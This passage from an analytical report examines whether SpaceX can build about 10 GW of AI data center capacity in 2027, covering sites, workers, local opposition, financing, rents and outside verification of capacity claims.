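SpaceX can still reach its target from a modest start because it can begin a building next summer and finish it by the end of that year. A company that takes two years per site would need to have 20 GW under construction now.

SemiAnalysis counted the 3.6 GW from its own site tracking, and the total probably includes Gun Range and Spam. SpaceX wants those two running in 2026, which would leave about 2.7 GW for 2027. Even with five-month builds, SpaceX would have to start another 7.3 GW between November and the end of July. That is 0.8 GW, or between one and two new MiniHards, every month for nine months.

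The plan requires SpaceX to add capacity much faster than it has at any one campus. Epoch AI estimates that the power available for computing at Colossus II rose from 490 MW on 6 April 2026 to 946 MW on 15 June, or about 0.2 GW a month. SpaceX would need four campuses growing that fast all year. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that Colossus II adds nearly 2 GW in just under a year. At that average rate, SpaceX would need five campuses.

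The target is also large compared with what others have built. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 GW of computing power, and SpaceX wants to add almost two-thirds of that in one year.

### The sites for 2027

SpaceX had named or discussed four main areas by early December. The chip figures below use the middle assumptions from the first section.

| Site | Planned size | Chips it could run | Status in early December 2026 |
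|---|---|---|---|
| Southaven, Mississippi | six data centers in all | perhaps 0.4 to 0.5 GW each | Gun Range and Spam under way |
| Port of Brownsville, Texas | 0.75 GW of turbines, about 4.3 GW of fuel cells | 0.5 GW at first, about 3 GW later | air permit for the turbines |
| Terafab, Grimes County, Texas | not public | unknown | talks with county officials |
| Cochise County, Arizona | 6 GW from the grid | about 5 GW | county vote on 9 December |

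Published figures for the size of the Brownsville campus range from a little over 1 GW to 10 GW, but the filings support much less than 10 GW. Even if SpaceX keeps the permitted turbines and installs all the fuel cells in the application that EconoTimes describes, the site could power only a little over 3 GW of chips.

The 10 GW figure comes from Tom's Hardware, which reported on a hearing notice that gave an initial cost of $24 billion. At the usual $50 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 0.5 GW, the same as the permitted turbines can support. The 444-acre site also seems too small for 10 GW. At the density planned in Arizona, it would hold a load of about 3.6 GW, and the power plant needs some of that space. The site is better described as having about 0.5 GW permitted and about 3 GW planned. The 10 GW figure may be SpaceX's company-wide target for 2027, applied to one site by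 mistake.

Construction was under way at Starbase in south Texas by 29 October, when a photograph published by Knuhtsen and colleagues was taken. They wrote that SpaceX was turning parts of its rocket-building and launch campuses into data center sites. Unlike most remote sites, Starbase has roads, workshops and a city government that grew up around the company. It could be the second campus to grow quickly if enough fuel cells arrive in time.

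Terafab is much less certain. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a chip factory with 100 million square feet of floor space and a power demand of more than 10 GW, and think the site will probably also have a data center for outside customers. Their evidence includes a recording of SpaceX representatives speaking with Grimes County officials. A data center can open long before a chip factory, so Terafab could add data center capacity in 2027 even if it makes no chips until 2028. But to open by December 2027, the data center would need a power supply and a construction start by next summer.

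Cochise County is the largest site with a detailed plan. ServerNews' *6 ГВт для ИИ в аризонских пустынях* (2026) reports that the application covers up to nine buildings of about 493,000 square feet each, opening in four stages. Each building would hold about 0.55 GW of chips, slightly more than MiniHard. SpaceX plans to spend roughly $50 billion there, according to Reuters' *SpaceX plans over $74 billion investment in Texas, Arizona AI campuses* (2026). By the usual rule, $50 billion pays for only one gigawatt, so the figure must exclude most of the chips or cover only an early stage.

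A lack of power will probably keep most of the Arizona campus out of the 2027 total. SpaceX says the nearby Apache power station would grow from about 1 GW to more than 6 GW (Occhino, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX is betting $74 billion on AI data centers*). Whoever builds those 5 GW will have to compete with many other buyers for turbines. A small first stage might run in 2027 if the existing grid has power to spare.

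Cochise County's planning staff recommended approval with 13 conditions (De Leon, 2026, *County planners recommend approving SpaceX's Cochise data center, with 13 conditions*). The planning commission doesn't have to follow the advice, and opponents can appeal its decision to the county's Board of Supervisors. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, asked for a delay until state and federal agencies finished their reviews. SpaceX replied that the vote settles where and on what conditions it can build, and that other agencies decide on the power later (De Leon, 2026, *SpaceX asks Cochise County to keep its Dec. 9 data center hearing*). A yes on 9 December would therefore not bring the site much closer to having electricity.

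Less than a week before the hearing, SpaceX asked to add about 600 acres, which would bring the campus to about 1,300 acres, according to Focal News' *SpaceX Expands Cochise County Data Center Request to 1,300 Acres* (2026). Residents said the change came too late for them to comment. The late change gives opponents a new argument for postponing the vote.

If the Brownsville campus reached its full 3.3 GW in 2027 and Arizona opened a quarter of its planned capacity, about 1.2 GW of chips, the two would provide 4.5 GW. Both assumptions are generous. To reach 10 GW, the low end of its plan, SpaceX would need another 5.5 GW from Southaven, Terafab and sites it has not announced, equal to about 12 more buildings the size of MiniHard. Four more buildings at Southaven would provide perhaps 2 GW, so SpaceX would still need several large sites that were not public in early December.

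### Electricians and other workers

SpaceX was already short of people at its existing sites. In early October it offered employees 20 percent extra pay for six-week assignments in Memphis and Southaven, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026), which cites an internal email seen by Business Insider. SpaceX can borrow engineers and technicians from its rocket business, which few other data center builders can do. But six-week assignments work best for a final push at one or two sites. It would be hard to staff a dozen sites this way for a whole year without slowing the rocket and satellite work.

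By two rough estimates, building 10 GW in a year would employ an average of 37,000 to 75,000 people. The lower estimate uses a Reuters report that the Arizona campus would create about 5,500 construction jobs. If that many people worked there for four years to build 6 GW, each gigawatt would take about 3,700 years of labor. The higher estimate uses the $15 billion per gigawatt assumed earlier for everything except the computing equipment. If a tenth of that pays for labor on the site, at $200,000 per worker per year, each gigawatt would take 7,500 years of labor.

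If 40 percent of the construction workers were electricians, SpaceX would need 15,000 to 30,000 electricians, or about 2 to 4 percent of those in the United States. Hiring that many would be hard because most electricians already have jobs and live far from Southaven, Mississippi, or Willcox, Arizona. Other data center builders and the new power plants also need electricians. An apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so training new electricians will not help in 2027. SpaceX can offer higher pay and move some of the work off-site by having factories assemble wiring, pumps and racks into large modules. Using a standard building design also helps, because crews can repeat the same tasks on each building.

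Pipefitters and welders could be nearly as scarce as electricians, because every liquid-cooled hall needs miles of leak-free pipe. A shortage of either trade would leave enclosed buildings with little equipment inside for months.

### Noise, homes and local votes

SpaceX plans to house some of its workers in the hundreds of homes it is trying to buy near its Memphis-area sites, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Buying 300 homes at $300,000 each would cost $90 million, which a gigawatt of chips earns in a little over three days at Cleanview's lower figure. With four workers in each, the homes would hold 1,200 people. A campus growing by 2 GW a year would employ about 7,000 to 15,000, so most workers would still need housing elsewhere.

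Buying homes also moves out the neighbors with the strongest complaints about noise, but people living farther away can still hear the turbines and chillers. SpaceX faces a noise lawsuit in Mississippi. Any damages would probably be small compared with the value of the chips. A court order limiting night work or requiring quieter equipment would matter more, because the company's schedule depends on crews working around the clock.

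Opposition has spread beyond Memphis. Occhino reports that voters sided against data center development in 37 of the 38 local contests with complete counts in November 2026. In Arizona, *Cochise County staff backs SpaceX's $50B AI data center near Willcox* (Davis, 2026) describes heavy public opposition, but the county staff still recommended a permit. On 17 November, commissioners in Cameron County, Texas, voted 3 to 2 against pursuing talks on a ten-year property tax exemption for the Brownsville campus. Starbase's commission will consider a tax break on 9 December.

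Losing a tax break is unlikely to stop SpaceX. A 0.5 percent annual tax on $24 billion would cost $120 million a year, about nine days' revenue from half a gigawatt of chips. A local government could stop a site altogether by voting down its zoning, but SpaceX has found ways around reluctant local governments. After Brownsville released the land near its port, Starbase annexed it (Garcia, 2026, *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center project in Starbase*; Occhino), and the project avoided Brownsville's moratorium.

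Fast construction also makes SpaceX's data centers harder to block by ballot measure. A measure often takes most of a year to reach voters, and a building that takes five months to construct can be running before then. Opponents have a better chance at sites where SpaceX still needs a zoning change or a new power line, as it does in Arizona. The backlash is therefore more likely to limit SpaceX's choice of new sites than to stop the buildings already under construction in Southaven.

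## Paying for ten gigawatts in a year

Adding 10 GW of compute in 2027 would cost SpaceX at least $225 billion, and perhaps $500 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $19.6 billion on everything it builds, including rockets, an annual rate of less than $80 billion. By early December it had arranged one very large financing for 2027, a lease of up to $51.3 billion of chips and related equipment, which covers at most about a fifth of the planned compute.

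Sellers of scarce equipment favor buyers who can commit money early, so financing directly affects supply. Buyers reserve turbines years ahead, and chips take so long to produce that someone has to guarantee payment about six months before they bring in any revenue. A builder that secures its money in September can buy little beyond what other customers have given up.

### The cost of a gigawatt

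Cape Fear Advisors derives two figures for capital expenditure per gigawatt from SpaceX's own numbers. For the lower, $22.5 billion, it takes the low end of SpaceX's fourth-quarter capital expenditure forecast of $35 billion to $40 billion, applies the third quarter's AI share of about 84 percent, and divides by 1.3 GW, the most SpaceX expects to add. The higher figure, $34.5 billion, is all AI capital expenditure through September, $58.8 billion, divided by the 1.7 GW then installed.

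The lower figure is probably too low. SpaceX's unpaid bills rose by $5.0 billion in the third quarter. Capital expenditure doesn't include the $3.9 billion of equipment that SpaceX received through leases and similar deals in the first half of the year. SpaceX also paid for some of the fourth quarter's buildings in earlier quarters.

Cape Fear Advisors calls $34.5 billion per gigawatt a ceiling because the $58.8 billion in spending includes data centers still under construction. But the spending excludes the cost of leased chips, which count toward the 1.7 GW, and this lowers the figure. These leases are large. *SpaceX Debt Jumped to $23 Billion Last Year* (Pau and Weinberg, 2026) ties much of the about $23 billion SpaceX owed at the end of 2025 to a lease with the investment firm Valor Equity Partners.

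Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues' $50 billion is an estimate for 2027, when most of the chips will be Vera Rubins, while SpaceX's past costs are for older chips. Other companies' costs fall in between. Cape Fear Advisors cites about $30 billion per gigawatt for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and about $37 billion for a site of its competitor Nscale. SpaceX builds faster than either and generates more of its own power, so it may spend less on everything other than the chips, but it also has to pay Nvidia's prices for those.

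| Cost per gigawatt | Compute added in 2027 | Bill for 2027 | Average per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22.5 billion | 10 GW | $225 billion | $56 billion |
| $34.5 billion | 10.5 GW | $362 billion | $91 billion |
| $50 billion | 10 GW | $500 billion | $125 billion |

SpaceX spent $18.4 billion in the second quarter and a very similar amount in the third, as it had forecast in August. The fourth-quarter forecast is about twice that. If SpaceX kept spending $35 billion to $40 billion a quarter through 2027, with the same share for AI, it could add between 5 and 6 GW at the lowest cost per gigawatt and less than 3 GW at the highest.

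### The money SpaceX already has

SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows $51.3 billion of cash at the end of September, twice as much as at the end of 2025. Operating profit in the third quarter was $2.8 billion, according to 金融界, after subtracting depreciation, the yearly loss in value of equipment SpaceX already owns. Adjusted EBITDA, which leaves out depreciation, interest and taxes, was $8.8 billion and is a better guide to the cash available for building.

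If SpaceX brings in the same amount in the fourth quarter and spends what it forecast, it will start 2027 with $20 billion to $25 billion. Another year at that pace would bring in $35 billion, and the new chip lease finances about $44 billion. The total is about $100 billion. Marketable securities would add to that total, while interest, taxes and rocket building would reduce it.

SpaceX would then be short by about $125 billion, $260 billion or $400 billion, depending on which cost per gigawatt is right. Musk expects annualized revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) to reach $100 billion by the end of 2026. If it does, and SpaceX keeps the same share of revenue as in the third quarter, the shortfall shrinks by about $25 billion.

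### What customers pay

Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, under a contract that runs to May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Google pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, and full payments began in October, according to Particle.news' *SpaceX Files $920 Million‑a‑Month Google GPU Lease Ahead of IPO*. A later contract is worth $13.3 billion a year. Together the three contracts come to about $39 billion a year, which is less than the plan's spending in a single quarter of 2027, even at the lowest cost.

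The rents are very high for the amount of computing. If the GPUs Google rents draw 2 kW each, Google pays about $50 billion per gigawatt a year. *Anthropic paying spaceXai $24b in revenue per nameplate GW* puts Anthropic's rent at about half that, and the cost of building the capacity it rents at $29 billion per gigawatt. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the ordinary market price at about $12 billion per gigawatt a year, based on $3 per GPU-hour.

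The table shows how long a gigawatt takes to earn back its cost at each rent. The last column is based on the assumption that SpaceX adds 10 GW at an even pace and rents out all of it, so the average new chip earns six months' rent in 2027.

| Rent per gigawatt a year | Payback at a cost of $22.5 billion | At $34.5 billion | At $50 billion | Rent from new chips in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | 23 months | 35 months | 50 months | $60 billion |
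| $24 billion | 11 months | 17 months | 25 months | $120 billion |
| $50 billion | 5 months | 8 months | 12 months | $250 billion |

SpaceX's claim that new equipment pays for itself in under a year is therefore plausible for the Google contract, but plausible for the Anthropic contract only at the lowest cost. Even if the equipment paid for itself in exactly one year, SpaceX would still need a lot of outside money in 2027, because it has to pay for the equipment upfront but collects rent monthly. At the highest cost and rent, new chips would bring in $250 billion of the missing $400 billion.

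Assuming that SpaceX will rent out all of the new compute is also optimistic. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues assume that it rents out only half of what it adds in 2027 and uses the rest for Grok and Cursor, its coding tool. At the highest rent, the rented half would bring in $125 billion.

These paybacks leave out electricity, staff, repairs, interest and idle time. The AI segment's accounts include most of those costs and imply a much longer payback. Its adjusted EBITDA was $4.95 billion in the third quarter, or about $20 billion a year, so it would take about three years to earn back the $58.8 billion invested. This estimate is somewhat unfair to SpaceX because part of the investment was still under construction, Google was not yet paying in full and the segment also pays for developing Grok. After depreciation and other charges, the segment's operating profit was $431 million.

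### The Apollo lease

SpaceX signed the new lease on 1 December with a company managed by an affiliate of Apollo Global Management, an American investment firm. *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) sets out the terms. SpaceX pays 15 percent of the price of each batch of equipment before the Apollo company buys it, up to $7.7 billion in total. It repays the rest over 19 quarters at about 8.28 percent interest, and can then buy the equipment for a nominal sum. Once all the batches are running, SpaceX will pay about $3.2 billion a quarter.

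The financing terms became harder for SpaceX during the autumn. The October version covered about $40 billion over 5 to 5.25 years (每经网, *SpaceX拟与阿波罗达成约400亿美元GPU设备融资租赁协议*, 2026) and required no advance payment. The interest rate is well above the 5.9 percent average on the bonds SpaceX sold earlier in the year, which adds about $1 billion to the first year's interest. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread*, took the higher rates as a sign of growing worry about AI.

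Investors still ordered more of the debt than was on offer, and the sellers increased the amount, according to Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026). MarketWatch's *Musk says SpaceX landed a $40 billion debt deal* (2026) reports that Musk credited SpaceX's investment-grade rating and its range of businesses. Other borrowers pay more. Cape Fear Advisors' *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (2026) lists rates of 9 to 15 percent on equipment loans that CoreWeave guarantees itself, and 12.3 to 16.9 percent for Fermi, a data center developer without a firm tenant.

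At the earlier estimate of $25 billion to $35 billion of Nvidia equipment per gigawatt, the lease covers enough equipment for 1.5 to 2.1 GW. SpaceX would need five to seven leases of that size for 10 GW. The advance payments would total $38 billion to $53 billion, about as much as the cash it held in September, and the quarterly payments would reach $16 billion to $22 billion. Apollo and Goldman Sachs called the November sale the largest GPU financing to date, so lenders would have to match or exceed that record several times in one year. SpaceX would also have to find money for buildings and power plants, which loans for chips don't cover.

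### Credit from Nvidia, and new shares

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect Nvidia to help through vendor financing, in which a seller lets the buyer pay later or supports its loans. Nvidia can afford this better than its prices suggest, because equipment it sells for $250 billion costs only about $63 billion to make. If SpaceX could pay for each rack six months after delivery, it would owe Nvidia $125 billion to $175 billion at any one time. At high rents, many of the racks would have earned a good part of their price by the time payment was due.

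SpaceX does not appear to have disclosed any such credit. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Nvidia already owns SpaceX shares. Nvidia has also set up a $500 billion financing platform with a group of investors. Four of the platform's six named partners also took part in the Apollo lease, but the filings don't show whether the lease is part of the platform. If Nvidia does lend on that scale, it would depend on SpaceX to repay it as well as for a large share of its sales. Nvidia would then lose both new orders and payment for old ones if demand for computing fell.

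SpaceX could also sell more shares. Dina (2026) reports in *SpaceX kicks off its debut investment-grade bond sale* that the company set out to borrow at least $20 billion within days of going public in June. At the $1.75 trillion valuation rumored before the listing, raising $100 billion would mean selling about 6 percent of the company. Shares never have to be repaid, so selling them is safer than borrowing for a business whose income could fall quickly. Shareholders might accept the sale, but the share price would probably drop if they thought SpaceX was selling because lenders had refused.

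### Ninety days' notice

Anthropic and Google can each cancel at 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can count on only about $6.5 billion from them at any time. The Apollo lease, meanwhile, commits it to repaying about $44 billion plus interest over nearly five years. If SpaceX returned the chips early, it would still owe the remaining balance plus a penalty. Google can also cancel or pay less if its GPUs arrive late, so SpaceX could lose an existing customer as well as new rent if it runs short of power.

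The rents are so high partly because tenants can leave within three months and so take little financial risk. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think Microsoft might sign for 3 GW on those terms at $50 billion per gigawatt a year. They also estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic can earn over $100 billion a year from a gigawatt of GB300s by selling access to their models. If that is right, few tenants will want to leave while computing is scarce.

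Lenders charge lower interest on loans backed by firmer contracts. CoreWeave pays 7 percent on a loan secured by its contract with Meta, less than SpaceX pays on its own credit. SpaceX could probably borrow more cheaply by signing tenants for five years, but the tenants would want lower rent in return.

The larger danger is that rents fall toward the ordinary price. SpaceX charges a premium because it can deliver large amounts of computing in three to five months, and much of that premium will disappear when other companies' data centers open. Most of Microsoft's new capacity, for example, will start to arrive about when SpaceX would be finishing its 10 GW. NextBigFuture's *Morgan Stanley Agrees SpaceX Can Deploy 8 Gigawatts of AI Data Center* calculates that the bank's forecast implies less than $12 billion of revenue per gigawatt in 2030.

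At a rent of $12 billion per gigawatt a year, the leased chips could still pay for themselves if they were fully rented. The lease payments work out to $6 billion to $9 billion per gigawatt a year, leaving $3 billion to $6 billion for the building, electricity and staff. If SpaceX rented out only half the chips at that price, the rent would at best cover the lease. SpaceX would then have to use profits from its Starlink internet service, whose segment earned $2.4 billion in the third quarter, or stop ordering chips.

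A lower rent would slow construction before it threatened the company, because SpaceX can lease fewer batches than the contract allows. The first deliveries under the Apollo lease are due in the first half of 2027. To have enough chips running by the end of that year, SpaceX probably needs several more financings the size of the Apollo lease by about June, before most of the new chips have earned any rent.

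## Checking progress from outside, and why analysts called the target achievable

SpaceX reports one compute total for the whole company each quarter, so outsiders have to combine satellite images, permits, suppliers' order books and company filings to learn which sites are growing and whether the chips there have power and cooling. SemiAnalysis has used such evidence to argue that SpaceX can reach about 13 GW by the end of 2027. The evidence makes 7 to 10 GW look realistic, but reaching 13 GW would take sites and power that SemiAnalysis had not yet found in November.

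### What outsiders can measure

An AI data center is hard to hide because most of its cooling equipment stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to tell one from a warehouse by its backup generators, electrical substation and rows of fans. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent and sharp enough to date land clearing and new roofs. To count the fans on a chiller, analysts buy commercial images that show details of 30 centimeters or less.

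The size and number of the fans indicate roughly how much heat a machine can remove. Epoch AI worked out this relationship from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It then calculates

IT power = number of cooling units × capacity of each ÷ cooling overhead

where IT power is the power for the computing equipment alone, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers gave an estimate of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what the water flow in a permit implies. Where Epoch AI had only a rougher figure to compare with, such as one calculated from the number of chips, its cooling estimates came to between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. It expects four out of five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site estimated at 1 GW could therefore easily have 0.7 or 1.4 GW.

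Larger errors occur when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Analysts could make a similar mistake at SpaceX's 2027 sites because Vera Rubin racks can be cooled with warmer water. On a 35°C afternoon, water at 51°C is 16 degrees warmer than the air, while water at 40°C is only 5 degrees warmer, so the same dry cooler could remove about three times as much heat from the warmer water. An analyst who applied figures from older sites would underestimate the capacity of the new halls.

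| Evidence | What it shows well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | roofs, coolers, turbines and batteries, with dates | chips, and whether the equipment is running |
| Thermal drone images | which turbines are hot | anything before or after the flight |
| Permit files | planned size, equipment models, sometimes the owner | delays, changes of plan and projects that never start |
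| Suppliers' order books | deliveries a year or more ahead | where the equipment will go |
| Company filings | chips installed and money spent | individual sites and the power available |

It is easier to locate turbines in images than to estimate their output. Cleanview estimated that Southaven had 59 turbines and about 1.3 GW in mid-May 2026, while SemiAnalysis counted 69 turbines and just over 1.2 GW in July. Unless SpaceX had replaced some turbines with smaller ones, at least one of the capacity estimates is wrong. Batteries are easier to count because their containers look alike, and Canary Media got its figure of 720 Megapacks by counting them.

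Permits identify machines more precisely, but those machines may not be installed yet. Mississippi's permit for the permanent Southaven plant lists 17 Titan 130 turbines, 16 Titan 350s and 8 ProEnergy PE6000s. Two months after the state issued it, Cleanview found that SpaceX had not installed any of them.

The earliest public evidence of new power supply comes from suppliers' order books. Solaris, a publicly traded turbine rental company, tells investors how much equipment it has on order. In September 2025 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues used its figures to show that xAI accounted for 67 percent of a 1,700 MW order book, or about 1,140 MW. Solaris expected to have over 1.1 GW running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027. Outsiders could therefore see part of the 2027 power supply almost two years ahead, though not which chips it would serve.

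The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images as one independent check alongside other evidence. Satellite tracking can miss whole sites. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a likely range of 30 to 79 percent, so a new SpaceX site might go unnoticed for some time.

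### Colossus 2 in January 2026

In January 2026 Musk said Colossus 2 was already operating as a gigawatt data center. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, the claim assumed 550,000 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI replied on 19 January that the site lacked the cooling to run that many chips at full power, even in winter. The site reportedly had about 350 MW of cooling and would probably not reach 1 GW until May.

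At 2 kW each, 550,000 chips draw 1.1 GW, and 350 MW of cooling is enough for fewer than 175,000 of them. The site was probably running even fewer. Epoch AI's current timeline lists only one working cluster at Colossus 2 on 13 January, with 110,000 chips and 239 MW of IT power. That day's image shows one array of dry coolers nearly complete and two more under construction.

SpaceX's own figures also contradict the claim. The company reported a total of 1.0 GW of nameplate compute across all its sites at the end of March. About 0.3 GW of that was at Colossus 1, which leaves about 0.7 GW for Colossus 2, more than two months after the announcement.

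How late Colossus 2 reached 1 GW depends on the measure. Counting cooling and other overhead, it probably passed 1 GW in May, as Epoch AI had predicted in January. Its IT power alone was still slightly below that, at 946 MW, in mid-June. Musk did not report 550,000 chips at the site until late September. His January claim was therefore four to eight months early, although SpaceX did eventually build what he had described.

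Epoch AI's forecasts have been both too early and too late. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of total facility power in February 2026, which was about three months too early. Its forecast for MiniHard was about four months too late. Epoch AI's published figures can also lag behind events. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW on 6 November, although Epoch AI later dated MiniHard's start to 28 October or before.

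Epoch AI's exact totals for Colossus 2 also depend partly on SpaceX's filing, which gave 210 MW for the first cluster, 220 MW for the second and over 400 MW for the next expansion. Epoch AI multiplied the running totals by 1.14 to allow for other computing equipment, which gives 239 MW, 490 MW and 946 MW. It then used images to check whether the site could support those loads. In June the cooling equipment was enough for about 850 MW and the power equipment for about 900 MW, both within about 10 percent of the 946 MW total. The images are therefore an independent check on whether and when the equipment was there.

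Adding the 340 MW of IT power given in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) gives a combined estimate for the two Memphis-area sites to compare with the company's total.

| Period | Epoch AI's estimate for both sites | SpaceX's nameplate compute |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | 0.83 GW (6 April) | 1.0 GW (end of March) |
| Summer 2026 | 1.29 GW (15 June) | 1.4 GW (end of June) |
| Autumn 2026 | 1.59 GW (late November) | about 2.0 or 2.2 GW (end of October) |

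Epoch AI's estimate has been lower than SpaceX's figure each time, and by autumn the gap was 0.4 to 0.6 GW. The estimate should be higher, because IT power includes storage and network equipment that SpaceX may leave out. The gap could be due to estimation error, or to chips that SpaceX had installed but could not yet run. The second explanation would fit the shortage of power around Memphis.

Epoch AI's estimate makes the low end of Musk's forecast for the end of 2026 look more likely than the high end. If Gun Range and Spam both open in December with about 440 MW of chips each, Epoch AI's total would rise to about 2.5 GW. Without them, it would stay near 1.6 GW unless SpaceX filled other halls with chips.

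### SemiAnalysis's argument

SemiAnalysis made its case in two articles. In August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues argued in four steps that SpaceX was on track for about 10 GW by the end of 2027:

1. SpaceX has repeatedly built data centers of 200 to 500 MW in about four to six months, so it has time to build many more before the end of 2027.
2. Over 30 suppliers of turbines, engines and fuel cells have equipment for sale, and SemiAnalysis lists what is available each quarter.
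3. The country has enough land with access to gas and easy permitting.
4. Customers pay up to $50 billion a year for a gigawatt that is available soon, which helps SpaceX finance the construction.

In November, Knuhtsen and colleagues added evidence from the sites. SpaceX had 3.6 GW under construction, and SemiAnalysis had identified over 9 GW of data center capacity and over 8 GW of power under Musk's management. They concluded that 13 GW was "possible", a weaker verdict than in August, when they had called the smaller target "real".

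SemiAnalysis's record gives the argument some weight. On 23 June, six weeks before Musk announced the first target, it told its customers that an order for 5 to 10 GW of additional capacity in 2027 was circulating among suppliers. On 14 September it identified over 2 GW of new sites at Colossus 2 and Starbase, before any of the halls there had started going up. But SemiAnalysis supplied these examples itself, and it has a commercial reason to mention the calls it got right. The June order shows only that SpaceX intended to expand, because a buyer can ask suppliers for 10 GW long before it has sites for it.

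It is less clear whether the prediction that Colossus 2 would be the world's first gigawatt data center came true. Epoch AI had expected Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana to pass 1 GW a month before Colossus 2, and still ranked New Carlisle first by IT power on 6 November. By late November, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 ahead, with 1,246 MW to New Carlisle's 1,037 MW.

### Where the argument is weakest

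Build times are the best-supported part of the case, although MiniHard took closer to eight months than five to start running. The build times all come from the Memphis area, so they don't show that SpaceX can build as fast in ten places at once.

The equipment list and the list of suitable sites are harder to judge because only subscribers can see them. Even a complete list of turbines for sale would not show how many SpaceX could win against other bidders. The high price of early compute gives every other builder the same reason as SpaceX to pay more for a turbine.

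Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues claimed only that there were enough sites for "a material ramp-up", which could mean much less than 10 GW. Each site also needs a permit, power, a finished hall and chips at about the same time. If each of the four had an 85 percent chance of being ready on schedule, independently of the others, only about half the sites would open on time. SpaceX can improve those odds by sending chips to whichever site is ready.

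The 9 GW figure falls short of 13 GW whether or not it includes existing sites. If it covers only new capacity, adding the 3 GW that SpaceX expects to have at the end of 2026 gives 12 GW. It more likely includes existing sites, because ServerNews' *SpaceX намерена запустить в 2027 году 10 ГВт мощностей ИИ ЦОД* (2026) describes it as what could be deployed at all the locations the analysts track, including Colossus. In that case, about 2 GW of the 9 GW was already running, 3.6 GW was under construction, and the remaining 3.4 GW or so existed only as plans and prepared land.

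| Stage in early November 2026 | Capacity | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Already running | about 2 GW | 2 GW |
| Under construction | 3.6 GW | 5.6 GW |
| Identified, not yet under construction | about 3.4 GW | 9 GW |
| Not yet identified | about 4 GW | 13 GW |

If SpaceX finished everything under construction and half of the identified sites, it would have 7.3 GW at the end of 2027, slightly below the 7.5 GW needed to satisfy Musk's August statement. Finishing all the identified sites would give it 9 GW, well above that level.

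The missing 4 GW doesn't rule out 13 GW, since a building that takes five months can start as late as July 2027. SpaceX chooses sites so late that an analyst's list in November is bound to be incomplete. SemiAnalysis found over 2 GW of new sites within about six weeks of its August article, and if it finds another 4 GW by the spring, SpaceX could still build there in time.

Starting construction before finding a power supply is a greater risk. SpaceX often does this, and Knuhtsen and colleagues present it as a sign of speed. It has worked so far around Memphis, where SpaceX could add trailers to an existing plant and already had a strong transmission line nearby. In a new county, the same approach could leave a finished hall waiting a year for turbines.

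Over half of the 8 GW may also come from turbines with uncertain delivery dates. NextBigFuture, a technology blog, reports that SpaceX has ordered twelve 380 MW turbines from Doosan, or about 4.6 GW, which is seven more turbines than Musk had confirmed in January. The permanent Southaven plant, the Solaris turbines and the TVA connection add about 3.3 GW, for a total close to 8 GW. SemiAnalysis may have counted differently, but if its figure includes the Doosan turbines and they arrive after 2027, the remaining 3.3 GW would not be enough to run even the chips SpaceX expects to have at the end of 2026.

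Colossus 2 already shows the problem on a smaller scale. ServerNews reports that its capacity should grow from 0.4 GW in January to 2.4 GW by the end of 2026, about what the 1.21 million chips Musk has planned there would draw. ServerNews counts 89 gas turbines that could produce about 2.5 GW, but the permit covers only 1.24 GW. With 1.2 GW from the grid, the site would be about 300 MW short. If the grid supplies only the "almost a gigawatt" Musk has since mentioned, the shortfall would be closer to 500 MW.

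### How the verdict spread

Two days after the November article, Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* brought that article's conclusion to a wider audience but misattributed it to "Semiaccurate", a different chip-industry publication. The headline called the target "realistic", a stronger word than "possible", though the text said it was doable "if the stars align".

ServerNews then summarized the Tom's Hardware article in Russian and repeated the wrong name, even though its link led to SemiAnalysis. All three articles rely on one analysis, though a reader who found them all might think that several groups of analysts had reached the same conclusion. Most of the data behind that analysis is for sale rather than public.

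### More cautious forecasts

Morgan Stanley's forecast is much lower but also older. In July 2026, according to NextBigFuture, Adam Jonas projected about 8 GW for SpaceX in 2028 and 16 GW by 2030, very little of it in space. Growing from 2 GW at the end of 2026 to 8 GW two years later would give SpaceX about 4 GW at the end of 2027 if capacity doubled each year, or 5 GW if it rose by the same amount each year. Jonas made the forecast before Musk announced either target, so it shows what a close follower of the company then thought likely, but it isn't a judgment on the October plan.

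S&P Global's *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) reported on 14 August that SpaceX was aiming for up to 20 GW of power and cooling, with about 15 GW "viewed as a more realistic outcome". The 15 GW figure is probably the company's own rather than an independent warning, because it appears in a summary of company guidance and matches what Musk had said on the earnings call ten days before. It also predates the October target. The same article reports that analysts raised their forecasts of SpaceX's 2026 AI spending by 39 percent after the call. They evidently expected the company to try, but the higher forecasts don't show that they expected it to finish on time.

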